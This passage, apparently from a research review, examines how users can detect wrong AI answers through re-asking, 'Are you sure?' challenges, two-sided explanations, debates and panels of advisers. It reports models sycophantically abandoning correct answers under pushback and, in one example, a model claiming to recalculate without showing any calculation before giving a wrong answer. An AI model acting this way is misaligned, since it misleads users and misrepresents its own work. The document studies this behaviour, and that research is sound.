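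The judge model can also overlook a disagreement or settle one in favor of the wrong answer, and a user who reads only the summary won't know. Summaries can lose good material too. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) reports that blending several models' answers kept only about a quarter of the good ideas that had come from a single model. That result concerns ideas rather than factual errors, but a correct fact that only one model found could be lost in the same way. Microsoft's version keeps both full reports, so a user can still look for it.

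Microsoft's post gives no figures on how Council affects accuracy or users' decisions. Its benchmark results are for Critique, a feature announced at the same time, in which one model revises another's draft before the user sees it. Critique does not show users where the models disagreed. It scored 7 points higher than the best system in the benchmark's original paper, and it improved factual accuracy by 2.6 points over the same assistant with a single model. Critique is the default, while users have to choose Council from a menu.

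## Answers that change when the user asks again

Users can look for inconsistency without any special interface by asking a question again in a new conversation, rewording it, or replying "Are you sure?" Asking in a new conversation tests whether the answer varies by chance. Objecting in the same conversation also tests how readily the model changes its answer when challenged.

### A new conversation or an objection

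If the user repeats the question in a new conversation, the model draws its answer from the same probabilities as before, P(answer | question), so a conflicting reply means that two samples disagree. If the user objects in the same conversation, the probabilities become P(answer | question, first answer, objection). The model is more likely to repeat its first answer because that answer is now part of the text it continues. The objection makes the model more likely to change its answer, even if the first one was right.

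In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) measured the effect of a user's objection separately from the effect of being asked again. They replayed short conversations about 760,000 times with eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Each replay contained a question, an answer and a request to answer again. In one version, the user also disagreed or expressed doubt, and in the control version, the researchers deleted that line. If a model changes its answer 50% of the time with the objection and 10% without it, the objection accounts for 40 of those 50 percentage points.

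In one example, a narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it, and the model has to say whether this was wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 answered "acceptable" in all 21 separate draws, so a user who asked again in a few new conversations would probably have seen the same answer each time. But when the user expressed the opposite opinion fairly confidently, the model changed its verdict to "wrong". In the control, it still answered "acceptable".

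Asking again in the same conversation without objecting is a weak test of randomness, because the model tends to repeat its first answer. When Huang and Zhang inserted a verdict that a model rarely gave, the model changed it only about half as often as independent draws would have. It changed the verdict even less often, at 37% to 40% of the independent rate, when the inserted answer included a rationale.

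A new conversation removes this influence, but it can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, studied 81 trivia questions that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, still got wrong after one request to answer again. Three more requests corrected two of the errors, and a new conversation corrected none. (The requests told the model to keep its answer unless it was sure it was wrong, which discouraged changes.)

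Telling the model the correct answer fixed 75% to 95% of the same errors, depending on the wording. But a user who knows the answer doesn't need the model, and Tran found that suggesting plausible wrong answers also made models abandon correct ones. Giving the model evidence was more useful than expressing doubt. One retrieved sentence corrected 67% to 76% of persistent errors if it contained the answer, and at most 12% if it didn't.

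### How often models reverse

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known early test, the FlipFlop experiment, which covered ten models of the time. Across five different objections, the models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points. The wording of the objection made a large difference, with models changing 27% of their answers after "Are you sure?" and 57% after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

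After the plain question, models changed 36% of their wrong answers and 25% of their right ones, so a reversal was a weak sign of error. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time. At that accuracy, out of 1,000 answers, they would change about 174 of the 700 right ones and 109 of the 300 wrong ones, so about 61% of the changed answers would have been right at first. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) also reports more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and that models overcorrected even when they had stated confidence above 95%.

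A more recent study, *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026), asked four models 200 hard math and reasoning questions, then replied either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" The researchers work at TELUS Digital, which sells training data and testing services to AI developers and so benefits if models seem to need them. The table shows how many answers changed in each direction.

| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": right to wrong | "Are you sure?": wrong to right | "You are wrong!": right to wrong | "You are wrong!": wrong to right |
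| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

GPT-5.2 gave up 54% of its right answers when the user asked "Are you sure?", which cut its accuracy from 66.5% to 33.5%. It gave up fewer when the user said it was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept most of its right answers after the question but gave up 71% of them when the user said it was wrong. The test had no control in which the user just asked for the answer again, so some of these changes may have been random.

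The same event can therefore mean opposite things. When GPT-5.2 moved between a right and a wrong answer after "Are you sure?", the first answer was the right one in 72 of 78 cases. For Gemini 3 Pro, it was the right one in only 2 of 9. A user who always accepted the new answer would gain slightly with Gemini and lose half of the right answers with GPT-5.2. (The counts leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, which a user would also see.)

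Easier questions produce fewer reversals in some models. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) tested models on about 2,500 solvable math word problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 98% of its right answers, even when the user suggested a wrong one by asking, "Shouldn't it be 36?" GPT-4o kept over 99%. But a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which had answered 95% of the problems correctly, kept only 57% of its right answers after "Are you sure?" Even if it had also changed every wrong answer, about nine in ten of the answers it changed would have been right. The scoring may exaggerate how often it abandoned right answers, because it also counted replies without a clearly marked final answer as incorrect.

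GPT-4o's reversals were a much better sign of error, since it changed about 28% of its wrong answers and under 1% of its right ones. But only 3% of its first answers were wrong, so between a third and a half of the answers it changed had been right. When it changed a wrong answer, the new one was usually wrong too, so a user who took the reversal as a correction would have been misled most of the time.

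Question difficulty probably explains part of the gap between the two tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On moral questions, Huang and Zhang found that a user's opposing opinion changed answers about 40 percentage points more often when the model's own sampled answers were split than when they all agreed. Reversals therefore carry some of the same information as disagreement between samples. But the samples all agreed on most questions in the set, and these questions contributed about half of the total effect in the models most affected by users' opinions.

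How often models abandon right answers when challenged has shown no steady trend since 2023, partly because each study uses different questions. When asked "Are you sure?", the ten FlipFlop models abandoned a quarter of their right answers on average, while the newer models range from about 1% to 54%. Small models still do badly. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two of them abandoned about 42% of their right answers under various objections and corrected only 13% of their wrong ones. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its answers to Huang and Zhang's moral questions when users stated an opposing opinion.

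### Corrections and capitulations

A low reversal rate isn't always good, because a model that never changes its answer can't correct a mistake. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes between abandoning a right answer when the user offers no new information and correcting a wrong answer when the user supplies evidence. As the title indicates, training a model not to abandon right answers can also make it less able to correct wrong ones.

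Users might be able to tell a correction from a capitulation by checking whether the reply shows new work. Huang and Zhang tested this on calculations with a known answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out intermediate values in 15% of its replies when simply asked again, and in 70% to 91% after most of the polite objections. Between 85% and 94% of the replies with visible work reached the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answers without showing work. When the user stated an opposing opinion, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

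A model's promise to recalculate is a sign of correction only if it shows the new calculation. In one conversation, Haiku had traced 54 rounds of a calculation to a correct conclusion. After the user disagreed, it said it would recalculate, but it showed no calculation and gave a wrong answer. An apology is no better a sign. In the FlipFlop experiment, Llama 2 7B apologized in 93% of its conversations, and its accuracy fell by about 14 points.

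### How people react to a changed answer

Few experiments have tested how people respond when a model reverses or corrects itself. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people chat with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The correction later came from Drew, from an "expert" chatbot or from a web page.

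All three corrections reduced belief in the claim about equally. But people who heard the correction from Drew rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7, compared with about 4.8 in the other two groups. Ratings of Drew's expertise showed a similar gap. The published statistics imply that these comparisons included only 102 of the 120 people. Several participants took the self-correction as a sign of honesty, and one said it had reinforced their trust.

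This is reasonable when the new statement is true, as it always was in the experiment. But people may give the same credit to a model that replaces a right answer with a wrong one, because both replies can sound equally candid. Sen and Lee didn't test that case. They also had no group in which the error went uncorrected, and they didn't measure whether people accepted Drew's later answers.

Tone may affect whether people see a change as sincere. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot that either stayed balanced or moved toward their opinion. When the chatbot's tone was neutral, people rated it as more authentic if it moved toward them (4.09 out of 7) than if it stayed balanced (3.71). When it was full of praise, they rated it as less authentic if it moved toward them (3.55) than if it stayed balanced (4.03). The discussions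 were about opinions, so nobody had to decide which of two factual answers to believe, but the result suggests that people may be least suspicious of a model that gives way without flattery.

TELUS Digital (2026) polled 1,000 American users of AI assistants. Of these, 60% said they had asked a question like "Are you sure?" at least a few times, and 14% said the assistant had changed its response. Among those who had seen a change, 25% thought the new response was more accurate, 8% thought it less accurate, 40% thought it about the same, and 26% couldn't tell which was correct. The company concludes that asking rarely improves accuracy, but it relied on the impressions of perhaps 140 people and didn't check which answers were right.

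People sometimes keep following a model that they later describe as unreliable. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 16 participants used a sycophantic model's answers throughout a task without access to the correct ones. Fifteen said its responses were neither reliable nor accurate, and 12 attributed this to its tendency to agree with them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, an assistant with a record of bad advice still persuaded people in 61% of the final trials in which they disagreed with it. In a survey at the end of the experiment, they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. Neither result shows whether people accept a model's answer after it reverses itself on a fact, but together they make it doubtful that one reversal would much reduce later reliance.

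### Checks in real conversations

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) found that users visibly checked or challenged the model's answer in 28.7% of 368,644 exchanges. In each exchange, the model made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's next message engaged with it. The conversations were mostly with ChatGPT, but also with Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and people had shared them publicly or agreed to release them.

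A check is a request for evidence, reasons or confirmation, such as "Are you sure?" or "What is your source?" A challenge disputes the answer or proposes another. A language model assigned the labels. A human coder who reviewed samples agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels, 92% of the "challenging" labels and 81% of the "accepting" labels, so the 28.7% figure could be off by several points.

The figure also leaves out answers that got no reply and replies that didn't engage with a claim. If those replies are counted, users questioned about 22% of the answers they replied to. Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most skeptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, users questioned at least 71% of the answers. Such conversations were more common in technical help (14%) than in writing (5%), perhaps because failing code gives people an obvious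 reason to object.

These records don't show whether checking succeeded, because Biswas and Lin didn't assess whether the models' answers were right and the transcripts don't record what people looked up elsewhere. After a check, the user's next message went along with the model's reply 44% of the time, checked again 22% of the time and challenged it 17% of the time. The 44% could include people who got a good source, people who were persuaded by a wrong reply, and people who gave up. Few answers gave users anything to inspect. While 32% referred to research, experts or other authorities, only 1.3% contained a web address.

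## Explanations that argue both for and against an answer

A user who doubts an answer can ask the model to argue against it, and an interface can request this automatically for every answer. This two-sided explanation lets people compare the arguments for and against the answer, while an ordinary explanation gives them only reasons to agree.

### Requested and spontaneous conflict

Nobody asked ChatGPT to contradict itself about Brazil. Conflicts like that one appear in some responses and not in others, so they can be a sign of error. A two-sided explanation contains a conflict because the prompt demanded one, whether the answer is right or wrong. In Bayes' rule, the share of right answers with a conflict (f) and the share of wrong answers with one (h) are then both 1:

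P(right | conflict) = p × 1 / [p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1] = p

When an explanation argues both for and against an answer, only the relative strength of the two arguments can help the reader judge whether the answer is right. Even that helps only if the case for the answer tends to look stronger when the answer is right. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and the case for its answer looks stronger for 70% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. The answer is then right about 85% of the time when the case for it looks stronger, and still about 71% of the time when it looks weaker.

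The two sides often don't contradict each other. Palod and colleagues had a model list reasons why an answer "might be correct" and reasons why it "might be incorrect", with up to 250 words for each. In one example, the answer was the correct value of an integral. The first list contains a valid derivation. The second describes mistakes someone could have made, such as getting −1 instead of 1 in one step, which would lead to a different option. Both lists can be true, since someone could have made those mistakes even though the answer is correct. A careful reader might notice that the second list never identifies an actual mistake. But a model could produce the same kind of list for a wrong answer if it failed to find the real mistake.

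### Checking claims from Wikipedia

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared two-sided explanations with ordinary ones and with search results. Eighty people each judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a dataset whose contributors tried to write claims that would fool other people. For each claim, software retrieved ten Wikipedia paragraphs, which ChatGPT used to write its explanations.

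There were five groups of 16 people. One saw only the claims, one saw the paragraphs, one saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, and one saw the paragraphs, the verdict and the explanation. The fifth group saw two ChatGPT arguments side by side, one that the claim was true and one that it was false, with no overall verdict.

ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people judged claims correctly when that verdict was right and when it was wrong. For d′, agreeing with ChatGPT's verdict counts as acceptance, including in the groups that never saw the verdict.

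| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
| Search results | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
| Search results and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% | 0.76 |

Compared with one-sided explanations, two-sided ones raised people's accuracy by 21 points when ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when ChatGPT was right. Both differences were statistically significant. But people's ability to tell when ChatGPT was right, measured by d′, hardly changed, so two-sided explanations mostly made them less inclined to agree with it.

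The 21-point gain to 56% came mainly from undoing the harm that wrong one-sided explanations had caused. People with no help scored 49%, and the 56% has a standard error of about 6 points, so it could be no better than guessing.

Accuracy with two-sided explanations is about 69% when weighted by how often ChatGPT was right, compared with measured accuracies of 74% with one-sided explanations and 73% with search results. At these rates, two-sided explanations no longer help once a model is right more than about 60% of the time. Someone who copied ChatGPT's verdicts would have scored 78%, but people in the two-sided group couldn't do that because they never saw the verdicts.

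People did about as well with the search results as with the two-sided explanations when ChatGPT was wrong, and somewhat better when it was right. But they took about two and a half minutes per claim with the search results, compared with one minute with a one-sided explanation.

### How people chose between the arguments

In 41.8% of cases, people in the two-sided group described reaching their judgment by comparing the strength of the two arguments. One person thought the supporting side was "trying too hard". Comparing them works only if ChatGPT's arguments for false statements are less convincing, and sometimes they weren't. For the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, the supporting argument had him third and the refuting argument had him fifth. Both gave the same total of 2,326 wins and cited Wikipedia, so a reader couldn't tell which was right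 without looking up the ranking.

However, a bad argument can contain errors that reveal its flaws. To refute the true claim that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons, ChatGPT wrote that Neptune has 14 known moons and that this contradicts the claim. It also counted proposals for future missions as visits. ChatGPT made these errors within a single argument and without being asked to, so they do help the reader.

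In another 26.9% of cases, people relied on both arguments reaching the same conclusion. This happened when ChatGPT failed or refused to argue its assigned side. For example, one false claim concerned the only verified original sled from *Citizen Kane*. People noticed that ChatGPT acknowledged more than one sled in both arguments, even though it began one of them by calling the claim true.

These failures were useful because they depended on the facts. A model that can argue any side well would give readers fewer such clues, so results from a 2023 version of ChatGPT may overstate how much explanations for and against an answer help when they come from current models. Newer models could also help by saying that one side has no good case.

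Spontaneous contradictions also mattered in the one-sided group. When people correctly rejected a wrong explanation, 40.7% of their stated reasons were that it contradicted itself. For instance, ChatGPT rejected the true claim that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York City. One reader remarked that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim.

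But people rejected only 35% of wrong explanations, so they cited contradictions in about 14% of all judgments of wrong explanations. When the Wikipedia paragraphs were also on screen, people who caught ChatGPT's errors cited its contradictions less often (15.9%) and mostly relied on the paragraphs (63.5%).

### Reading both arguments before a conversation

People can also read both arguments before questioning the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this with 192 people, who each answered four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first gave their guess as a probability. Half of them read two model-written arguments, one for each answer. Everyone then discussed the question with GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and gave a final probability.

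When asked directly, the model had answered three of each participant's four questions correctly. Participants knew that it was right most of the time.

People who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who hadn't. The two groups' improvement did not differ significantly in the planned test (p = .43). Neither group was more accurate than the model alone, which was right 75% of the time.

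In an exploratory analysis, people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate on questions that the model got wrong (p < .001). The researchers saw no matching loss on the other questions. If there was no loss at all, the overall four-point difference implies a gain of about 16 points on the quarter of questions that the model got wrong.

That would be better than the trade-off in the experiment by Si and colleagues, but the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. Each participant saw only one question that the model had got wrong, which leaves about 96 judgments per group. A planned test came closer to measuring discrimination between right and wrong answers. It compared how far people moved toward the model's right answers with how far they moved toward its wrong ones, and reading both arguments did not significantly widen that gap (p = .48).

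The clearest effect of reading the arguments was that people deferred less to the model. They moved toward its answer by 1.07 on the log-odds scale, compared with 1.60 for people who hadn't read the arguments. Someone who started at 50% confidence in the model's answer would end at 74% after reading the arguments and 83% without them.

Less deference didn't make people's probabilities more accurate. The Brier score, which measures the squared distance between stated probabilities and what turned out to be true, was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without (lower is better). Recchia and colleagues note that trusting the model more was a good policy when it was right three quarters of the time.

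The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer to a question that the model had originally got wrong. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 supported the right answer this time, so a new sample was enough to correct the error. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from several questions, or did both. The remaining 12 included slips, prior knowledge and lucky guesses. People in both groups therefore seem to have caught errors largely by finding contradictions that nobody had asked the model to produce.

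The 2026 conference version of *Confirmation Bias* describes this as a preliminary experiment and limits its negative conclusions to the simple methods it tested. Participants couldn't look anything up, so they had no independent way to check which argument's facts were right.

### Hard science problems

In the experiment by Palod and colleagues with high school graduates, people always saw the model's answer, and half of the answers were wrong. The paper gives precision and recall for each kind of explanation. Recall is the share of right answers that people accepted, which is the correct-acceptance rate. It was 67.7% with two-sided explanations and 75.0% with one-sided ones. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, and it was 59.1% and 56.2%. Because there were as many wrong answers as right ones, the wrong-acceptance rate follows from these two numbers:

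Aw = Ac × (1 − precision) / precision

For two-sided explanations, this gives 67.7% × 40.9 / 59.1, or about 47%. For one-sided explanations, it gives 75.0% × 43.8 / 56.2, or about 58%. (The paper also prints acceptance rates directly. They differ from these by up to a point and a half, with 74.0% instead of 75.0% for one-sided explanations.)

| What people saw with the answer | Ac | Aw (derived) | d′ | User accuracy |
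| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing else | 60.9% | 53% | 0.19 | 53.8% |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58% | 0.46 | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 47% | 0.54 | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 64.6% | 52% | 0.32 | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55% | 0.57 | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only two-sided explanations genuinely improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They argue that only this group accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone. But their figures show the same pattern for summaries of reasoning traces. According to the rates printed in the paper, people who saw summaries accepted about 6 percentage points more of the right answers and 3 points fewer of the wrong ones than people who saw only the answer.

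The full traces are a bigger problem for the claim. People who read them were right exactly as often as people who read two-sided explanations, and their d′ was slightly higher. They also accepted more answers overall, 64.5% compared with 57.3%. Half the answers were wrong, and the additional right answers that trace readers accepted were offset by the additional wrong ones, so accuracy was the same.

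Two-sided explanations did have the lowest wrong-acceptance rate, which matters if accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

### What about 25 people per group can show

The published percentages are consistent with 24 people in most groups, each judging four right and four wrong answers, which would give 96 judgments for each acceptance rate. If those judgments are independent, the standard error is about 0.19 for each d′ in the table and about 0.26 for the difference between two of them.

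The difference between traces and two-sided explanations is 0.03, which is too small to rank them. Two-sided explanations beat one-sided ones by 0.08, less than a third of a standard error. Even their largest gain, 0.35 over the answer alone, is only about 1.3 standard errors. Wrong acceptance is 11 points lower with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones, with a standard error of about 7 points.

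A new experiment would need about 100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.35 in d′, and about 2,000 per group for a gain of 0.08. It may need more because judgments by the same person are probably correlated. Half of each person's problems were the same four that everyone else saw. This makes the groups easier to compare, but the results depend heavily on those four problems.

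The breakdown by familiarity involves even fewer judgments. Among people who thought they might solve a problem given more time, accuracy was 64.0% with two-sided explanations and 47.4% with the answer alone. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, accuracy was 61.5% with two-sided explanations and 80.0% with the answer alone. Perhaps reading the case against an answer leads knowledgeable people to abandon a correct judgment, but 61.5% could be as few as 8 judgments out of 13.

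People accepted 60% of answers when they rated the two-sided explanation helpful and 51% when they didn't, a much smaller gap than with reasoning traces. Someone can find a two-sided explanation helpful because it gives them a reason to reject the answer.

In both this experiment and the one by Si and colleagues, replacing one-sided explanations with two-sided ones lowered acceptance of wrong answers (by 21 and 11 points) and of right answers (by 14 and 7 points), while sensitivity (d′) rose only slightly (by 0.02 and 0.08). Two-sided explanations therefore most likely make users more cautious, but little or no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

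### Conflicts found in the evidence

An explanation can instead report conflicts that already exist in the source documents, rather than arguments a model writes on request. *Show me the evidence* included such explanations in its fact-checking experiment. Software picked out passages that agreed or disagreed with each other or with the claim, and a model described how they affected the system's certainty.

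People who saw these explanations used 71.4% of the system's right verdicts and 32.1% of its wrong ones. Those who saw ordinary explanations used 76.1% and 39.5%. The differences weren't significant, and d′, which measures how well people distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones, was about 1.0 in both groups.

The explanations could also misread the evidence. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. The evidence included a headline denying that a professor had said this. The explanation cited the headline as contradicting the claim, then cited the words "never generate" from the same headline as supporting it. One participant described some of the system's output as "very contradictory and confused".

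Leaving out the recommendation doesn't ensure that people weigh the evidence. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested a system that offered evidence for and against each option but recommended none. People had to choose which evidence to open, but they opened little of it, and their decisions didn't improve significantly.

### Letting the two sides reply

In most of these experiments, neither argument responded to the other. A reply could expose a false statement that a reader would miss, such as Torre's ranking. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had two copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources argue over claims about COVID-19 for three rounds. The 68 participants could question either side. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debates to 70.1% after them. In sessions with a single adviser,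 accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

The comparison is biased toward debate because the researchers assigned the single adviser a side that was wrong about half the time. The published counts imply that people accepted the adviser's position in 84% of sessions when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. At those rates, a single adviser that was right about 70% of the time would match the debates. Still, debate helped people who held mainstream views on COVID-19, who switched from a right judgment to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of sessions with one adviser.

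Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested written debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between two statements before and after reading one debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

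This result is weaker support for debate than the 16-point rise suggests. The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so even people who guessed at random after reading would have improved on average. The percentages are consistent with 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the single-adviser group. With groups of that size, the debate group's final 57.6% is only about 1.5 standard errors above chance, and its nine-point lead over the single-adviser group is about 1.2 standard errors.

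## Several AI advisers that agree or split

An interface that shows when sampled answers conflict also shows when they agree, which happens far more often with an accurate model. Whether the display reduces overreliance therefore depends partly on how people respond to agreement. The best evidence on this comes from experiments that gave people advice from several sources at once.

### A second opinion on movie reviews

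Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked people to judge whether 20 movie reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI model's verdict, which was right for 15 of the reviews. In the first experiment, with 428 people, three of the four groups also saw the verdict of another person, who had judged the review without seeing the AI's answer. This person agreed with the AI about 77%, 50% or 30% of the time, depending on the group.

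All three groups accepted fewer of the AI's verdicts, both wrong and right, than people who saw the AI's verdict alone. With the peers who agreed most often, acceptance fell by 12 percentage points for wrong verdicts and 6 for right ones. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, these changes roughly cancel out, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

The researchers also estimated how people reacted to agreement and dissent on individual reviews. Converting their regression coefficients to probabilities gives these approximate acceptance rates for an average participant and review, using the peers who agreed most often:

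| Second opinion | AI's right verdicts accepted | AI's wrong verdicts accepted | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87% | 79% | 0.33 |
| Agrees with the AI | 83% | 71% | 0.43 |
| Disagrees with the AI | 67% | 55% | 0.32 |

The peer's disagreement lowered acceptance of the AI's verdict by 20 points when the AI was right and by 24 when it was wrong, but didn't change how well people told right verdicts from wrong ones. Agreement, if anything, made people slightly less willing to accept the AI's verdict, perhaps because they had seen the peer disagree on other reviews and trusted the AI less in general.

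People also reacted strongly to dissent that was almost uninformative. The AI was right 75% of the time overall and 57% of the time when the most agreeable peers disagreed with it, so their dissent was a real but weak sign of error. When the least agreeable peers disagreed, the AI was right 74% of the time, so their dissent was almost no evidence of error. These peers were right on only about 42% of the reviews, which is worse than guessing. Yet their dissent still lowered acceptance of correct verdicts by about 14 points. Participants got no feedback, so they had no direct way to learn whose dissent to take seriously.

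These results are harder to apply to careful readers, because most participants must have skimmed the reviews and relied on whatever verdicts were on the screen. The median participant finished the first experiment in 176 seconds, but reading all 20 reviews, at 280 to 300 words each, would take over 20 minutes at an ordinary speed.

The second experiment, with 516 people, tested whether the stated source of the second opinion mattered. Some participants were told that it came from another person, and others that it came from a second AI model trained with a different algorithm. In both cases, the opinions were the same human ones as before. The stated source had no significant effect on how much people relied on the main AI, so they seem to have reacted to the content of the opinion rather than its origin. In two of the four groups with second opinions, accuracy was significantly lower than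 in the group without them.

### Asking for the second opinion

Much of the harm came from second opinions that disagreed with the AI when it had judged a review correctly, so Lu and colleagues next let people decide when to see a second opinion. If people ask mainly when the AI is wrong, they will see fewer of these misleading disagreements.

The 336 participants in this third experiment had little sense of when to ask. Those who used the button at least once and were paired with the agreeable peers asked on 51% of the reviews that the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right. About two thirds of the people who had the button never pressed it. Among everyone who had it, acceptance of right verdicts fell significantly, but acceptance of wrong ones did not.

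The result looks better for the 31 people who had the agreeable peers and asked at least once. The researchers matched each of them with a similar person from the group without second opinions. Those who asked accepted 47% of wrong verdicts, compared with 61% for their matches (p = .009), and the published accuracy figures imply that both accepted about 80% of right verdicts. The second opinions may not explain the difference, though. The matching used characteristics such as age, education and scores on a short reasoning test, but it couldn't account for effort, and people who request a second opinion may also be more likely to read the review. The 44 people who asked the least agreeable peers accepted fewer right verdicts as well as fewer wrong ones.

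### Panels of one, three and five

A larger panel of advisers can split unevenly, while a single second opinion can only agree or disagree. Tsuchiya and Baba tested this in *More Isn't Always Better* with 348 people recruited in Japan, of whom 260 took part in the main comparison of panel sizes. Each participant made 50 predictions of one of three kinds: whether an American in the 1994 census data earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again.

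Participants first answered alone, then read advice from one, three or five AI advisers and gave a final answer. Each adviser was a decision tree, a program that reaches a verdict through a series of simple questions about the case. The researchers picked trees that were right in exactly 70% of cases but made different mistakes. GPT-4o turned each tree's main reasons into a short explanation. Participants had to identify the factors each adviser stressed before they could continue, so they probably read the advice more closely than ordinary users would.

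Three advisers were better than one in two of the three tasks. Average accuracy on incomes rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy on dating rose from 64% to 68%. Panel size made no significant difference to predictions about reoffending. Five advisers weren't significantly better than one in any task.

Agreement among the advisers had a much larger effect than the number of advisers. In the income task, people whose first answer was wrong switched to the correct answer in 90% of cases when all three advisers gave it, and in 46% when only two did. People whose first answer was right kept it in 21% of cases when all three advisers were wrong, and in 60% when only two were. A single dissenting adviser thus helped many people keep correct answers, but also left many wrong answers uncorrected.

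This trade-off appears in all three tasks. The table averages the switch fractions across them. Its second column shows how often the majority would be right if the advisers made errors independently.

| Advisers' votes | Majority right, if errors are independent | Switched to a right majority | Switched to a wrong majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One adviser | 70% | 46% | 41% |
| Two to one | 70% | 38% | 33% |
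| Three to two | 70% | 26% | 27% |
| Three to none | 93% | 68% | 68% |
| Four to one | 93% | 53% | 46% |
| Five to none | 99% | 77% | 59% |

In most rows, people followed the panel almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right. The exception is the five-to-none row, but unanimous panels of five were seldom wrong, so the 59% figure is based on few cases. Overall, the votes changed how readily people switched but did little to help them tell good advice from bad. Lee and colleagues' experiment with sampled passages gave a similar result.

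The second column follows from a simple rule. If advisers are equally accurate and their errors are independent, each vote against the majority cancels one vote for it, and only the margin matters. With accuracy p and a margin of m votes, the majority is right with probability

p^m / [p^m + (1 − p)^m]

A three-to-two majority is therefore no better than one adviser, and four to one is as good as three to none. But for the same margin, people were less willing to switch when more advisers dissented. They seem to have reacted to the dissent as well as to the margin, though the comparison involves different people and cases. The trees learned from the same data, so their errors overlapped and the true probabilities for large margins are lower than the table shows.

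This overlap may help explain why five advisers were no more helpful than three. If the extra two mostly repeat the mistakes of the first three, the majority answer hardly becomes more accurate, however well people use it.

### The near-even split

When the panel of five split four to one, participants' final answers were more accurate than their first ones in every task, but when it split three to two, accuracy did not improve significantly in any task. Confidence fell after three-to-two splits, from 3.79 to 3.17 on a scale of 0 to 6 in the income task and from 3.54 to 3.13 in the reoffending task. Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that a near-even split leaves people hesitant and confused.

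People also had less to gain from a split panel. Their first answers were right about 64% of the time, and a three-to-two majority would be right about 70% of the time at best. Cases that divide the advisers are probably hard for them, which would lower that figure. People who kept their own answer after a three-to-two vote may have been sensible to do so.

The published averages allow a rough check. They include how often people ended up right after first disagreeing with the majority. Let x be the share of those disagreements in which the majority was right. Then

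final accuracy = x × (switch fraction toward right answers) + (1 − x) × (share of right answers kept)

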